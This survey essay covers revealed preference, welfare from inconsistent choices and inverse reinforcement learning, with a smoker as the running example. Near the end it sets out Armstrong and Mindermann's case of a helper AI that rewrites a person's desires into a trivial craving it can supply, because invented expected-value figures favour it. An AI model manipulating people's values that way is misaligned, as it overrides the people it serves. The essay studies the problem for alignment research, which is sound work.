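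In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2012) note that Hausman sees beliefs and desires as part of everyday reality, like tables and chairs rather than electrons, because economists use them in almost the same way as everybody else. Dietrich and List agree that they are real but think a sceptic deserves an argument for this. One weakness of the comparison with electrons is that physicists can detect electrons in many independent ways, while Sen's and Hausman's examples suggest that evidence about a preference usually depends on assumptions about other mental states.

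Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics doesn't need to describe the brain. If Franz walks to a café because he wants a coffee and believes the café sells it, the explanation doesn't depend on which neurons were active. Dietrich and List think the more radical neuroeconomists are wrong to try to reduce the theory of choice to neuroscience. But they treat the mind, which includes wants and beliefs, as a higher level of description than the brain. An economist can therefore ignore Franz's neurons and still need to know what he wanted. So even if Gul and Pesendorfer's argument from physiology succeeds, it doesn't show that economics can ignore the mind.

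Recent defenders of revealed preference mostly argue for a narrower claim. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016), Christopher Clarke argues that when economists assign someone a preference, they can mean it simply as shorthand for how the person chooses. He separates this view from more dubious doctrines that critics often associate with it, such as a general distrust of anything unobservable. His defence concerns what "preference" means, so it doesn't require economists to ignore surveys or brain scans, which may be good evidence of how someone would choose.

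Kate Vredenburgh's *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2020) addresses the complaint that a summary of choices can't explain them. Different psychological processes can produce the same pattern of choice, as when one shopper compares prices carefully and another follows a habit. An explanation that leaves out the process can cover both, and Vredenburgh argues that bringing many cases under one pattern of reasoning explains them. This defends revealed preference as a form of explanation, but an economist who wants to know why one shopper changed her buying habits and the other didn't will still need to know the process.

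Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) is the most direct reply to the problems of the apple and the poison. She concedes that economists need to know something about a person's mind to describe the options as that person sees them. Once they have, they can still treat preferences as patterns of choice among those options. Sen's guest consistently prefers leaving the last apple to taking it, and Romeo chooses between death and what he takes to be life without Juliet. This keeps the account of preference behavioural but gives up the idea that choices can be interpreted without any psychology. It also limits what we can learn from a preference. Maya, who is misinformed, prefers smoking with the harm she believes it causes, and we can't infer from that what she would choose if she knew the real harm.

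In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Francesco Guala sides with neither camp. He treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes. Fragility is also a disposition. A glass and a biscuit are fragile for different reasons, and a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a person can prefer tea to coffee without ever having faced the choice, and economists can say so without knowing what in the person causes the preference. Guala's account rejects the claim that preferences are only observed choices, but it also explains why economists have not had to say whether preferences are states of mind.

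Economists can ignore motivation only while the causes of people's choices stay the same. To predict how a warning label would affect cigarette sales, an economist has to ask what makes smokers buy cigarettes.

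## Can choices show what is good for a person without a theory of mistakes?

To judge whether a policy such as a warning label makes smokers better off, economists have traditionally assumed that people are better off with whatever they would choose. This assumption gives a clear answer only if people make the same choice regardless of when and how the options are offered, and often they don't. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment from 1990 in which students who had been given a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, choosing between the same mug and money, valued it at $3.12. The mug itself doesn't explain the difference, and neither figure is obviously the right one.

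### Counting only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed to keep measuring welfare by a person's choices, but only where those choices agree with each other. The paper separates the options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day, the order of a menu, or whether someone has just handed her the mug. Option x counts as better than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

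Suppose one student would behave in both ways seen in the experiment. She would always take the mug over $2 and always take $10 over the mug, so the method ranks those pairs. She would keep the mug rather than sell it for $5, but would choose $5 over the mug if she didn't own it, so the method doesn't rank the mug against $5.

The ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't be circular. If tea were better than coffee, coffee better than cocoa, and cocoa better than tea, a person offered all three could never choose any of them. Since people do choose something, at least one of the three comparisons must be false. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice. They treat choices as a guide to welfare simply because they are the person's choices, without claiming that they reveal a hidden goal, so the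 basic method needs no theory of mistakes.

The method cannot rank smoking against abstaining for the Maya who gives way to temptation, because she locks the packet away in the morning and buys it in the evening. Suppose the evening's pleasure is worth 10 to her and she discounts everything in the future by 30%. She would choose to smoke at both times if the later harm were below 10, and to abstain at both times if it were above about 14.3. The harm is 12, so her choices conflict. If she discounted the future by only 5%, they would conflict only for harms between 10 and about 10.5. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their ranking approaches the ordinary one as inconsistencies shrink. The method therefore works best for people who are nearly consistent, but economists least need a new method for those people.

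The misinformed Maya is a worse problem. She buys in the evening and refuses the box in the morning. Both choices favor smoking, so the method ranks it above abstaining, even though each packet leaves her worse off. She would stop buying if she read an accurate label, but counting that choice as well would only remove the ranking, not put abstaining above smoking.

### Discarding the evening

To judge what is good for either Maya, an economist has to disregard some of her choices. One could argue for disregarding the tempted Maya's evening choices, because temptation is strongest then, or her morning choices, because she may not appreciate that far ahead how good a cigarette will be. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict and conclude that patterns of choice cannot resolve it.

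Asking Maya which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she has to answer at a particular time. If she answers in the morning, she is as far from the evening as she was when she made the disputed choice. Someone could then ask which of her answers should count, and so on without end. Going with the majority doesn't help either, because the majority depends on what is counted. At every moment before the evening she would side with her morning choice, but nearly all the decisions she actually faces are in the evening. Even a clear majority might still be wrong, since the best conditions for deciding may be rare.

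Bernheim and Rangel would instead disregard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit, because they evidently hadn't noticed the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if there is evidence of such a misunderstanding and the choice contradicts those the person makes when there is no such evidence. The evidence can come from a test of what she knows or from a brain scan. For addiction, they cite neuroscience suggesting that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when familiar cues are present. If the sight of a packet does this to Maya, her evening purchases rest on a bad forecast, and the box is a better guide to her welfare.

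But the tempted Maya, as described, has the facts right and only gives the future less weight, so evidence about how well informed she is would give no reason to discount her evening choices.

### Mistakes that show up in bets

Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin think choices can reveal some mistakes as well as preferences. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they imagine a woman who bets on a fair coin. Before any flips, she prefers a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails to one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. After three heads in a row, she switches to the second bet, although it pays $2.50 less on average. If she wants to win as much as possible on average, she must now think the chance of tails is above 54%. After three tails, she makes the opposite switch. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of heads, tails is due.

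Once economists know this, they can interpret her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she is offered two bets. The first pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. The second pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. If she prefers the first, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, the side she thinks is due, so she presumably likes oranges more than apples. An economist who insisted she makes no mistakes would have to suppose she enjoys betting on a change of side, and could then learn nothing about her taste in fruit.

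The inference assumes that she prefers more money to less and doesn't care which side of the coin brings it. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, accept that such assumptions may involve value judgements, but reply that standard economics needs them too. For example, a person may give to charity whenever someone asks. She may be glad of the chance, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. Even if she is perfectly rational, her donations look the same in both cases.

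Bets can also reveal a person's mistakes about her own behaviour. Offering Maya a small prize for correctly predicting whether she will buy that evening would show whether she expects to. If she regularly bets that she won't and then does, she is wrong about herself. This works only if her behaviour is predictable. If she sometimes resists, she may bet on abstaining to give herself a reason to abstain, and Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases.

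Even a clear mistake may not show which choice was better. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that in advance, but asks for anaesthetic during labour. There are at least two possible explanations. If she could not imagine the pain beforehand, her later choice is better for her. If she still wants a natural birth but cannot go through with it, her earlier choice is better. Maya's failed bets can be explained in the same two ways. She may underestimate in the morning how much she will want a cigarette, or she may give in to a craving she would rather resist.

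Further evidence can help distinguish these explanations. Köszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin users valued a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose valued it significantly less than those who were currently deprived, although all of them were choosing for the same future situation. Self-control problems don't easily explain this, since the users' present state should not affect how much they will need the drug later. The natural explanation is that people underestimate a craving when they aren't feeling it. This gives some support to evening Maya. But to conclude that she is right, an economist must also assume that people judge a cigarette correctly while craving one. Köszegi and Rabin make the equivalent assumption about hungry people and food, yet allow that people may judge impulsive purchases better when they don't feel the impulse.

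### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object to correcting choices for error, which they call preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to work out what the agent would have chosen without the shell. Infante and colleagues think the method makes sense only if people behave as though they were built this way, though nobody believes they literally are. Psychologists have found many mechanisms that make choices depend on context, but no separate mechanism that produces consistent preferences underneath.

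Their main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate "nudging" people towards better decisions, would ask what Joe would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine that Joe has all of these, so he knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front of him. His choice may still depend on the display, in which case he has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

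They make a similar point about economists who correct a patient's answers about risky treatments by undoing the patient's distorted weighting of probabilities. The patient was told the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. The patient may depart from expected utility theory without believing anything false, like a lottery player who enjoys hoping to win.

The objection has less force when facts provide an independent standard. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy identical electricity on a more expensive tariff are probably making a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The coin bets also have an independent standard, since a fair coin has a known chance of landing tails. There is no such standard for choosing between cake and fruit, or between morning and evening.

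### The replies

The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered that we can tell what matters to Joe without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues reply that regret also depends on context. Joe may regret eating the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that too. Hausman's argument would be stronger if Joe regretted the cake in both contexts and the fruit in neither, and researchers could test whether he does.

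*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes are consistent. An economist could correct people's choices to make them consistent without the dubious psychological assumption that an inner reasoner had already done so. But Joe could become consistent by always taking the cake or always taking the fruit, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

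Bernheim and Rangel have the best answer, because Bernheim defines welfare by choice itself and not by an underlying goal. Their method doesn't assume that Joe has a preference between cake and fruit, and it leaves the two unranked if his choices conflict. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that the method survives the criticism if its normative foundations are suitably rethought. However, the method avoids the inner agent partly by leaving more options unranked. An economist who wants to rank more of them must decide which conditions make a person fit to choose.

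### Opportunity instead of satisfied preferences

Robert Sugden would stop trying to decide which preferences are correct. He instead values people's opportunities to make voluntary transactions with one another, whether or not their preferences are stable (Sugden 2023, *Self-realisation and usefulness*). By this standard, the opportunity criterion, a street where Maya can buy both cigarettes and lockable boxes is better than one where she can buy neither, whatever she ends up doing. Infante and colleagues think this suits an economist who advises citizens rather than a planner who acts on their behalf. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

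Sugden argues that competitive markets are good at providing such opportunities. In a related result, Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every choice counts and firms maximise profit, no feasible alternative to the outcome of a competitive market is unambiguously better for everyone. This holds for almost any pattern of consumer behaviour, partly because conflicting choices leave so many alternatives unranked. If an economist excludes some of the consumers' choices, there may be a feasible alternative that is unambiguously better for everyone.

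Several critics object that Sugden ignores how people come to have their preferences, and so neglects their autonomy. The misinformed Maya has every opportunity to buy something she wouldn't want if she knew the facts. Sugden (2021) replies that opportunity takes priority over welfare and over parts of it, such as health. He argues as a contractarian, judging institutions by what each person could agree to. His argument may be a good reason to let shops sell cigarettes, but it doesn't establish whether smoking is good for Maya. The box is also hard to judge by opportunity, because it gives her an extra opportunity in the morning and takes one away in the evening. Deciding which matters more again means choosing between morning Maya and evening Maya.

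### Who decides what counts as a mistake

If Maya is misinformed, we can learn most of what we need from evidence. A quiz can show that she has the risk wrong, medical records can show the actual risk, and her purchases after she learns it show what she wants when she is informed. We still have to assume that choices based on true beliefs are a better guide to what is good for her than choices based on false ones, but that is hard to dispute.

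If she is tempted, evidence can show that she chooses differently in the morning and the evening, whether she expects to, and perhaps whether the sight of a packet distorts her forecasts, but not how much weight she ought to give the future. An economist who calls her evening purchase a mistake is therefore making a normative assumption. Applied economists often have to make such judgements. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, notes that they sometimes exclude preferences from welfare in their models because they judge those preferences normatively irrelevant.

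Economists can leave it partly to the people they study to judge which of their choices are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants an incentive to report which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke their own rules. Many revised their choices to follow the rules, which is good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. This approach would work for Maya only if she endorsed the same rule about smoking in the morning and in the evening.

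## Does a complete record of behaviour reveal what a person values?

An economist who calls Maya's evening purchase a mistake has seen only some of her choices, and might hope that seeing more would show whether it was one. In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked what we could learn from seeing all of a person's choices. He imagined having a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to use these to find any reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem, because real systems have limited computing power and see only a small part of anyone's behaviour. Even so, he thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

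The table makes prediction trivial, because it lists what Maya would do after a tax, what she would do if offered the box at eight in the morning, and what she would answer if asked whether she wants to stop. But a program that copies the table will only do what Maya would have done. Someone who wants a program to do better than people, say at planning a city, has to tell it which parts of human behaviour to keep and which to correct. That is why Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair".

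Ordinary machine learning doesn't supply such a model. Engineers improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a model that treats the evening cigarette as a lapse predicts exactly as well as one that treats it as a pleasure. Christiano didn't expect biology to settle the question either. He thought that if the human brain is optimising anything, it is probably reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values. He made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is about right.

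### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They write a person's complete behaviour as a policy, π, which gives an action for every situation. A planner, p, takes a reward function, R, and produces a policy. An account of a person is a pair of planner and reward function, and it fits if

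p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. With that planner, Maya would smoke at night whether she valued her health, her savings or the number of pigeons in the park.

Some of the accounts that fit Maya's behaviour are easier to see if her life contains only two situations. She turns down a cigarette in the morning and smokes one in the evening.

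| Account of Maya | Morning reward (abstain, smoke) | Evening reward (abstain, smoke) | Planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the higher reward | Leave her alone |
| Perfect minimiser | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the lower reward | Get her to smoke in the morning and abstain in the evening |
| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed routine | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
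| Values health, weakens when tired | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher reward when fresh, the lower when tired | Help her abstain in the evening |

All four accounts reproduce both choices. Adding situations doesn't help distinguish them, because each can be extended to cover every entry in Christiano's table. In the maximiser account, whatever Maya does has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. In the minimiser account, those rewards have their signs reversed and the planner seeks the lowest. In the account where Maya wants nothing, the planner contains a copy of the whole table. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three accounts degenerate.

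A helper that can't tell which account is right also has no strategy that is sure to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and others, who measured regret, the gap between what a helper achieves and the best it could have achieved. For any strategy, there is some reward function under which the helper's regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the helper must either give Maya a cigarette or withhold it. If it gives her one when smoking is worth −1 to her and abstaining is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it achieves 0 on average when the best choice would achieve 1, so its regret is 1, and no strategy can guarantee less.

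### The older ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour fits many reward functions, even assuming the person plans perfectly. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If every reward is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward function of zeros fits anything. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still faces this problem, and handles it by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrators do best compared with some other behaviour that the programmer knows or assumes to be much worse.

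Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), studied how much ambiguity about a person's rewards an observer can remove by watching more behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change which options the person prefers. Some of it comes from watching the person in too few situations. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or want the shortest route, and an observer can find out which by watching what she does when roadworks make the coast road longer. But no observation can rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because a person who is indifferent to everything might do anything.

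When researchers know the planner, they can say exactly what remains ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for a planner much like the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 1:

reward for action a in situation s = log(probability of a in s) + ν(s) − γ × average ν(next situation)

Here γ is the person's discount factor, and ν can assign any number to each situation. If Maya smokes on 95% of evenings and we ignore everything that happens afterwards, the formula makes smoking worth about 2.9 more to her than abstaining, whatever ν is, which is much the same as the earlier answer. Her choices don't reveal ν, so they don't show how good or bad her evening is as a whole. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover even this, up to a single constant, by watching someone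 with the same rewards under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

But the figure of 2.9 depends on which planner we assume. If Maya were just as strongly drawn to worse options, the same 95% would mean that smoking was worth 2.9 less to her than abstaining. Observing her in other situations wouldn't show which planner she has, because reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves her behaviour the same in every environment. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann consider the ambiguity they describe worse than the older ones.

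### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

Nobody seriously believes that Maya is a perfect minimiser, partly because the idea seems needlessly complicated. When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this principle would work here. They measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

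Their proof starts with the shortest program that produces an account fitting Maya's behaviour. One more instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives her behaviour. A few more turn that behaviour into any of the degenerate accounts, for instance by treating it as a fixed routine and adding a reward function that is always zero. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra instructions take 100, no degenerate account needs a program longer than 1,000,100 bits. The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of Maya, but only if they already knew that account.

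Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every account has an opposite of about the same complexity, because describing the opposite takes little more than adding two minus signs to the original. For the account in which Maya values her health but weakens when tired, the opposite is one in which she wants to smoke all day, does the reverse of what she wants in the morning, and smokes as she wants to in the evening.

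Even given these proofs, the sensible account could be the shortest, with the others only slightly longer. A small difference could matter, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves an account's weight for every extra bit. An account that is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. But a difference that small might disappear in a different programming language. To show that Occam's razor fails, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the sensible account is much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it.

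Part of their argument is that human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people has to include such details. But this doesn't separate the sensible account from the degenerate ones, because the details are facts about behaviour, and a fixed routine that reproduces the behaviour has to include them too. The sensible account adds a verdict that the digits' influence is an error, while paying more for tastier chocolate is not. The degenerate accounts need no list of such verdicts, because the maximiser never errs and the minimiser always does.

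Armstrong and Mindermann have better evidence that behaviour doesn't contain those verdicts. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Two observers could therefore both have Christiano's table and still disagree about which entries are mistakes. One of them may be wrong, but the table would not show which.

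They also point out that thinkers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from errors. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few of them conclude that the laws must be complicated. The brain might contain separate mechanisms for wanting and for making errors, in which case the shortest program for Maya's behaviour might well include both. Somebody would still have to decide which part of the program represented her values.

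Another doubt about the argument is that physicists could also construct degenerate theories. One such theory is that the universe began empty and its only law is a list of everything that has happened since. Physicists reject it partly because it doesn't predict what would have happened if they had run a different experiment. Christiano's table does cover such alternatives for Maya, since it has an entry for every situation she could face. An account of her values therefore can't be justified by predictions that the table leaves out.

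Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, but a fixed routine runs as quickly as the behaviour it copies. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate accounts but allows mixtures of them, such as one in which Maya follows a routine in the morning and maximises reward in the evening.

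### Labels, speech and brains

Yet people often judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Perhaps a program could learn to do so from examples, much as a child learns what a doorknob is without a definition. Programmers would start with a network that predicts behaviour well without dividing each person into a planner and a reward function, then show it thousands of cases that people had labelled "wants a walk" or "wants to be liked". The network would form a concept of wanting, with fuzzy edges like most concepts, and apply it to new cases.

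Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out learning values from labelled examples, because it is about behaviour without labels. They explain that people can infer one another's values because people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People who label the examples pass these normative assumptions on to the network. This works well where the labellers agree. But one person may label Maya's evening "wants a cigarette" and another "gives in to a craving", and more examples like these will only show the network how often people use each label.

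Asking Maya doesn't solve the problem, because Christiano's table already includes everything she would say. Her remark that she wants to stop is evidence about her values only if we assume she knows what she wants and is telling the truth. If we model her as a perfect maximiser, we can explain the remark simply by assigning her a reward of 1 for making it.

Brain data can add information that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite reward functions lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but he has been betting as if he holds it. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that he has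 the better hand, and call so that he can enjoy winning.

If Alice were a computer program, we could look inside. A program whose goal is to win money estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. A program whose goal is to please Bob estimates the chance from his manner and calls if it is below a half. But we can tell these programs apart this way only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that, and neurons have no labels. *Learning human preferences*, a post on the subject, distinguishes knowing what an agent does (black-box knowledge), knowing how it works internally (white-box knowledge), and knowing what its internal parts mean. A scan might reveal a wish that Maya never acts on or mentions, but only if scientists have some reason to call that pattern of activity a wish and not a fear.

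### Lewis's platitudes

The philosopher David Lewis had posed a similar puzzle decades earlier in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, down to the particles in his brain, and have to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and wasn't proposing a practical method.

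Lewis answered that they do so with the help of principles that everyone already uses to understand people, which he called "a mass of platitudes of common sense". He listed six, most of them about language. Under the Rationalization Principle, we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, we should credit him with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing. "Ought" here means in our opinion, which Lewis defended on the grounds that the alternative is to go by an opinion we don't hold.

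These two principles rule out the strangest accounts of Maya. A fixed routine gives her no reason for anything she does, and it is uncharitable to suppose that she always pursues what she least wants. Choosing between the maximiser and the Maya who values health is harder. The Rationalization Principle favours the maximiser, because that account gives her a good reason to smoke in the evening. Charity arguably favours the other, since most of us think health matters as much in the evening as in the morning.

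Lewis expected conflicts of this kind. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example, and accepted that several compromises between the principles might be equally good. But he refused to accept that two different accounts of someone's desires could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that some principles were missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't contradict him, because it allows any planner, including ones that Lewis's principles exclude.

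Lewis holds that the platitudes define "desire", so someone who calls Maya a perfect minimiser has misunderstood the word. Armstrong and Mindermann treat similar principles as assumptions that someone has to add. In either case, an engineer would have to give the program these principles, because Christiano's table doesn't include what people mean by "desire".

Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) corrected the original paper by arguing that we should interpret Karl as a member of a kind. Lewis compared him to a faulty pocket calculator. A certain state of its circuits counts as having a particular number in memory because the state plays that role in other calculators of the same model, even if the fault stops it from doing so in this one. By the same reasoning, a state of Maya's brain could be a desire for health because of what it does in most people, even if it fails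 to influence her in the evening. This gives an observer some factual basis for calling her evening behaviour a malfunction, but it is less useful for weaknesses that nearly everyone shares.

Lewis hoped that decision theory would let an interpreter derive beliefs and desires from choices. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that existing versions of the theory can't do this. The version Lewis relied on determines only the product of how likely a person thinks something is and how much she wants it, so it can't distinguish the earlier smoker who feared illness more from the one who thought it likelier. Stronger versions can separate the two quantities, but they require either preferences about impossible acts or information about people's minds that physical facts alone don't give. Charity doesn't solve this problem, because three charitable interpreters with different values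 will interpret the same person differently.

### How much has to be assumed?

We can exclude the degenerate accounts by assuming only that people want some things, usually act to get them and sometimes fail. But this doesn't exclude slightly altered accounts, such as one in which Maya values health except between six and ten in the evening. Excluding that one takes a further assumption, and someone who kept excluding such accounts one at a time would eventually have written out the whole sensible account by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function, together with enough data, will suffice, but they don't know how many are needed.

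The theorem shows that inferring values from behaviour requires assumptions about how the two are connected, but these could be implicit in a network's learned parameters instead of stated in a psychologist's equations. Most people can recognise a friend's lapse without being able to define one, and a network trained on their labels might learn to do the same.

How much detail the account needs also depends on what it is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is often unnecessary to find a single reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. A helper deciding whether to fit a smoke alarm in Maya's flat can assume that she wants to stay alive and needn't know how she feels about cigarettes, but one deciding whether to hide the evening packet has to judge whether she really wants to smoke.

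Assumptions that merely make a bad account unlikely may not be enough for a powerful helper. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that can change what a person wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving Maya alone achieves 10 by her present values. The helper could instead make her crave something trivial that it can supply without limit. That would achieve 500 if the new craving counted as her real value, and 6 if her present values were the real ones. If the helper gives the craving a 1% chance of being her real value, it expects

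0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94

This is more than 10, so it changes Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann say a helper overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. By this definition, giving Maya the new craving overrides her present values, but a helper can apply the definition only after someone has settled which reward function is hers.

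## How much does a wrong model of human error distort inferred values?

Anyone who infers values from behaviour has to assume something about how people plan, and that assumption is bound to be somewhat wrong. Suppose a player in a maze can collect one point a single step away or ten points four steps away, and the game ends when she collects either. She looks only two steps ahead, so she doesn't notice the ten points and takes the one. A program that observes her initially assigns equal probability to the far prize being worth 0 or 10 to her.

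Suppose the program models her as Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1 and treats the game as a single choice between two prizes. It then predicts that she will take the near prize 73% of the time if the far one is worthless, but only about once in 8,000 games if the far one is worth 10. Once she takes the near prize, the program's estimate of the probability that the far one is worth 10 falls from one half to about 1 in 5,900. A program that correctly models her as looking only two steps ahead would predict the same choice in either case, so its estimate would stay at one half.

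Assuming more randomness only delays the mistake. With a beta of 0.1, one game lowers the chance to about 36%, but ten identical games lower it to about 1 in 390. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a program meant only to imitate someone doesn't need to get that person's values right. This program would imitate the player fairly well, but if it controlled a robot that fetched prizes for her, the robot would bring her one point instead of ten.

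### Options, information and plans

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans described other ways a program can misread a person. It may be wrong about what she can do, what she knows or what she is planning.

If a program's model of someone's choices includes an option she didn't have, the program will infer that she dislikes it. Suppose Maya's shop doesn't sell nicotine patches, but the program includes them among her options. Every packet of cigarettes she buys then counts as a decision against patches. Researchers call this error a misspecified choice set. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found it can be catastrophic in some cases. It can also be unclear whether someone chose at all. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex.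 If software labels the blow as an action, it counts as evidence of what he values, though philosophers and neuroscientists might disagree with that label.

A program can just as easily be wrong about what a person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The hospital's records leave out blood pressure, so a standard program might conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. A hospital that acted on this conclusion would give every patient with low blood pressure the wrong treatment.

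Benac and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the doctors chose nearly optimally, and calculate the minimum amount of missing information needed to make their decisions look optimal. This doesn't recover the missing information, but a large amount is a warning that the records may be incomplete. The records fit both explanations, that the doctors made mistakes or that information is missing, so the choice between them depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the record-keeping more.

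Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and AI researchers independently arrived at much the same formula for noisy choice. But economists usually assume that the person chose the best option, and that her choice looks random only because she knew things the observer didn't. On this view, if Maya buys cigarettes on 95% of evenings, she may have had a cold on the other 5%.

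Rawat and Rust describe a study that used this approach to infer what Danish car buyers want from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most Danes better off. But if buyers underestimate what they will spend on petrol, a model built on the assumption that they foresee it will underestimate how much they care about the cost, and its predictions of who gains may be wrong.

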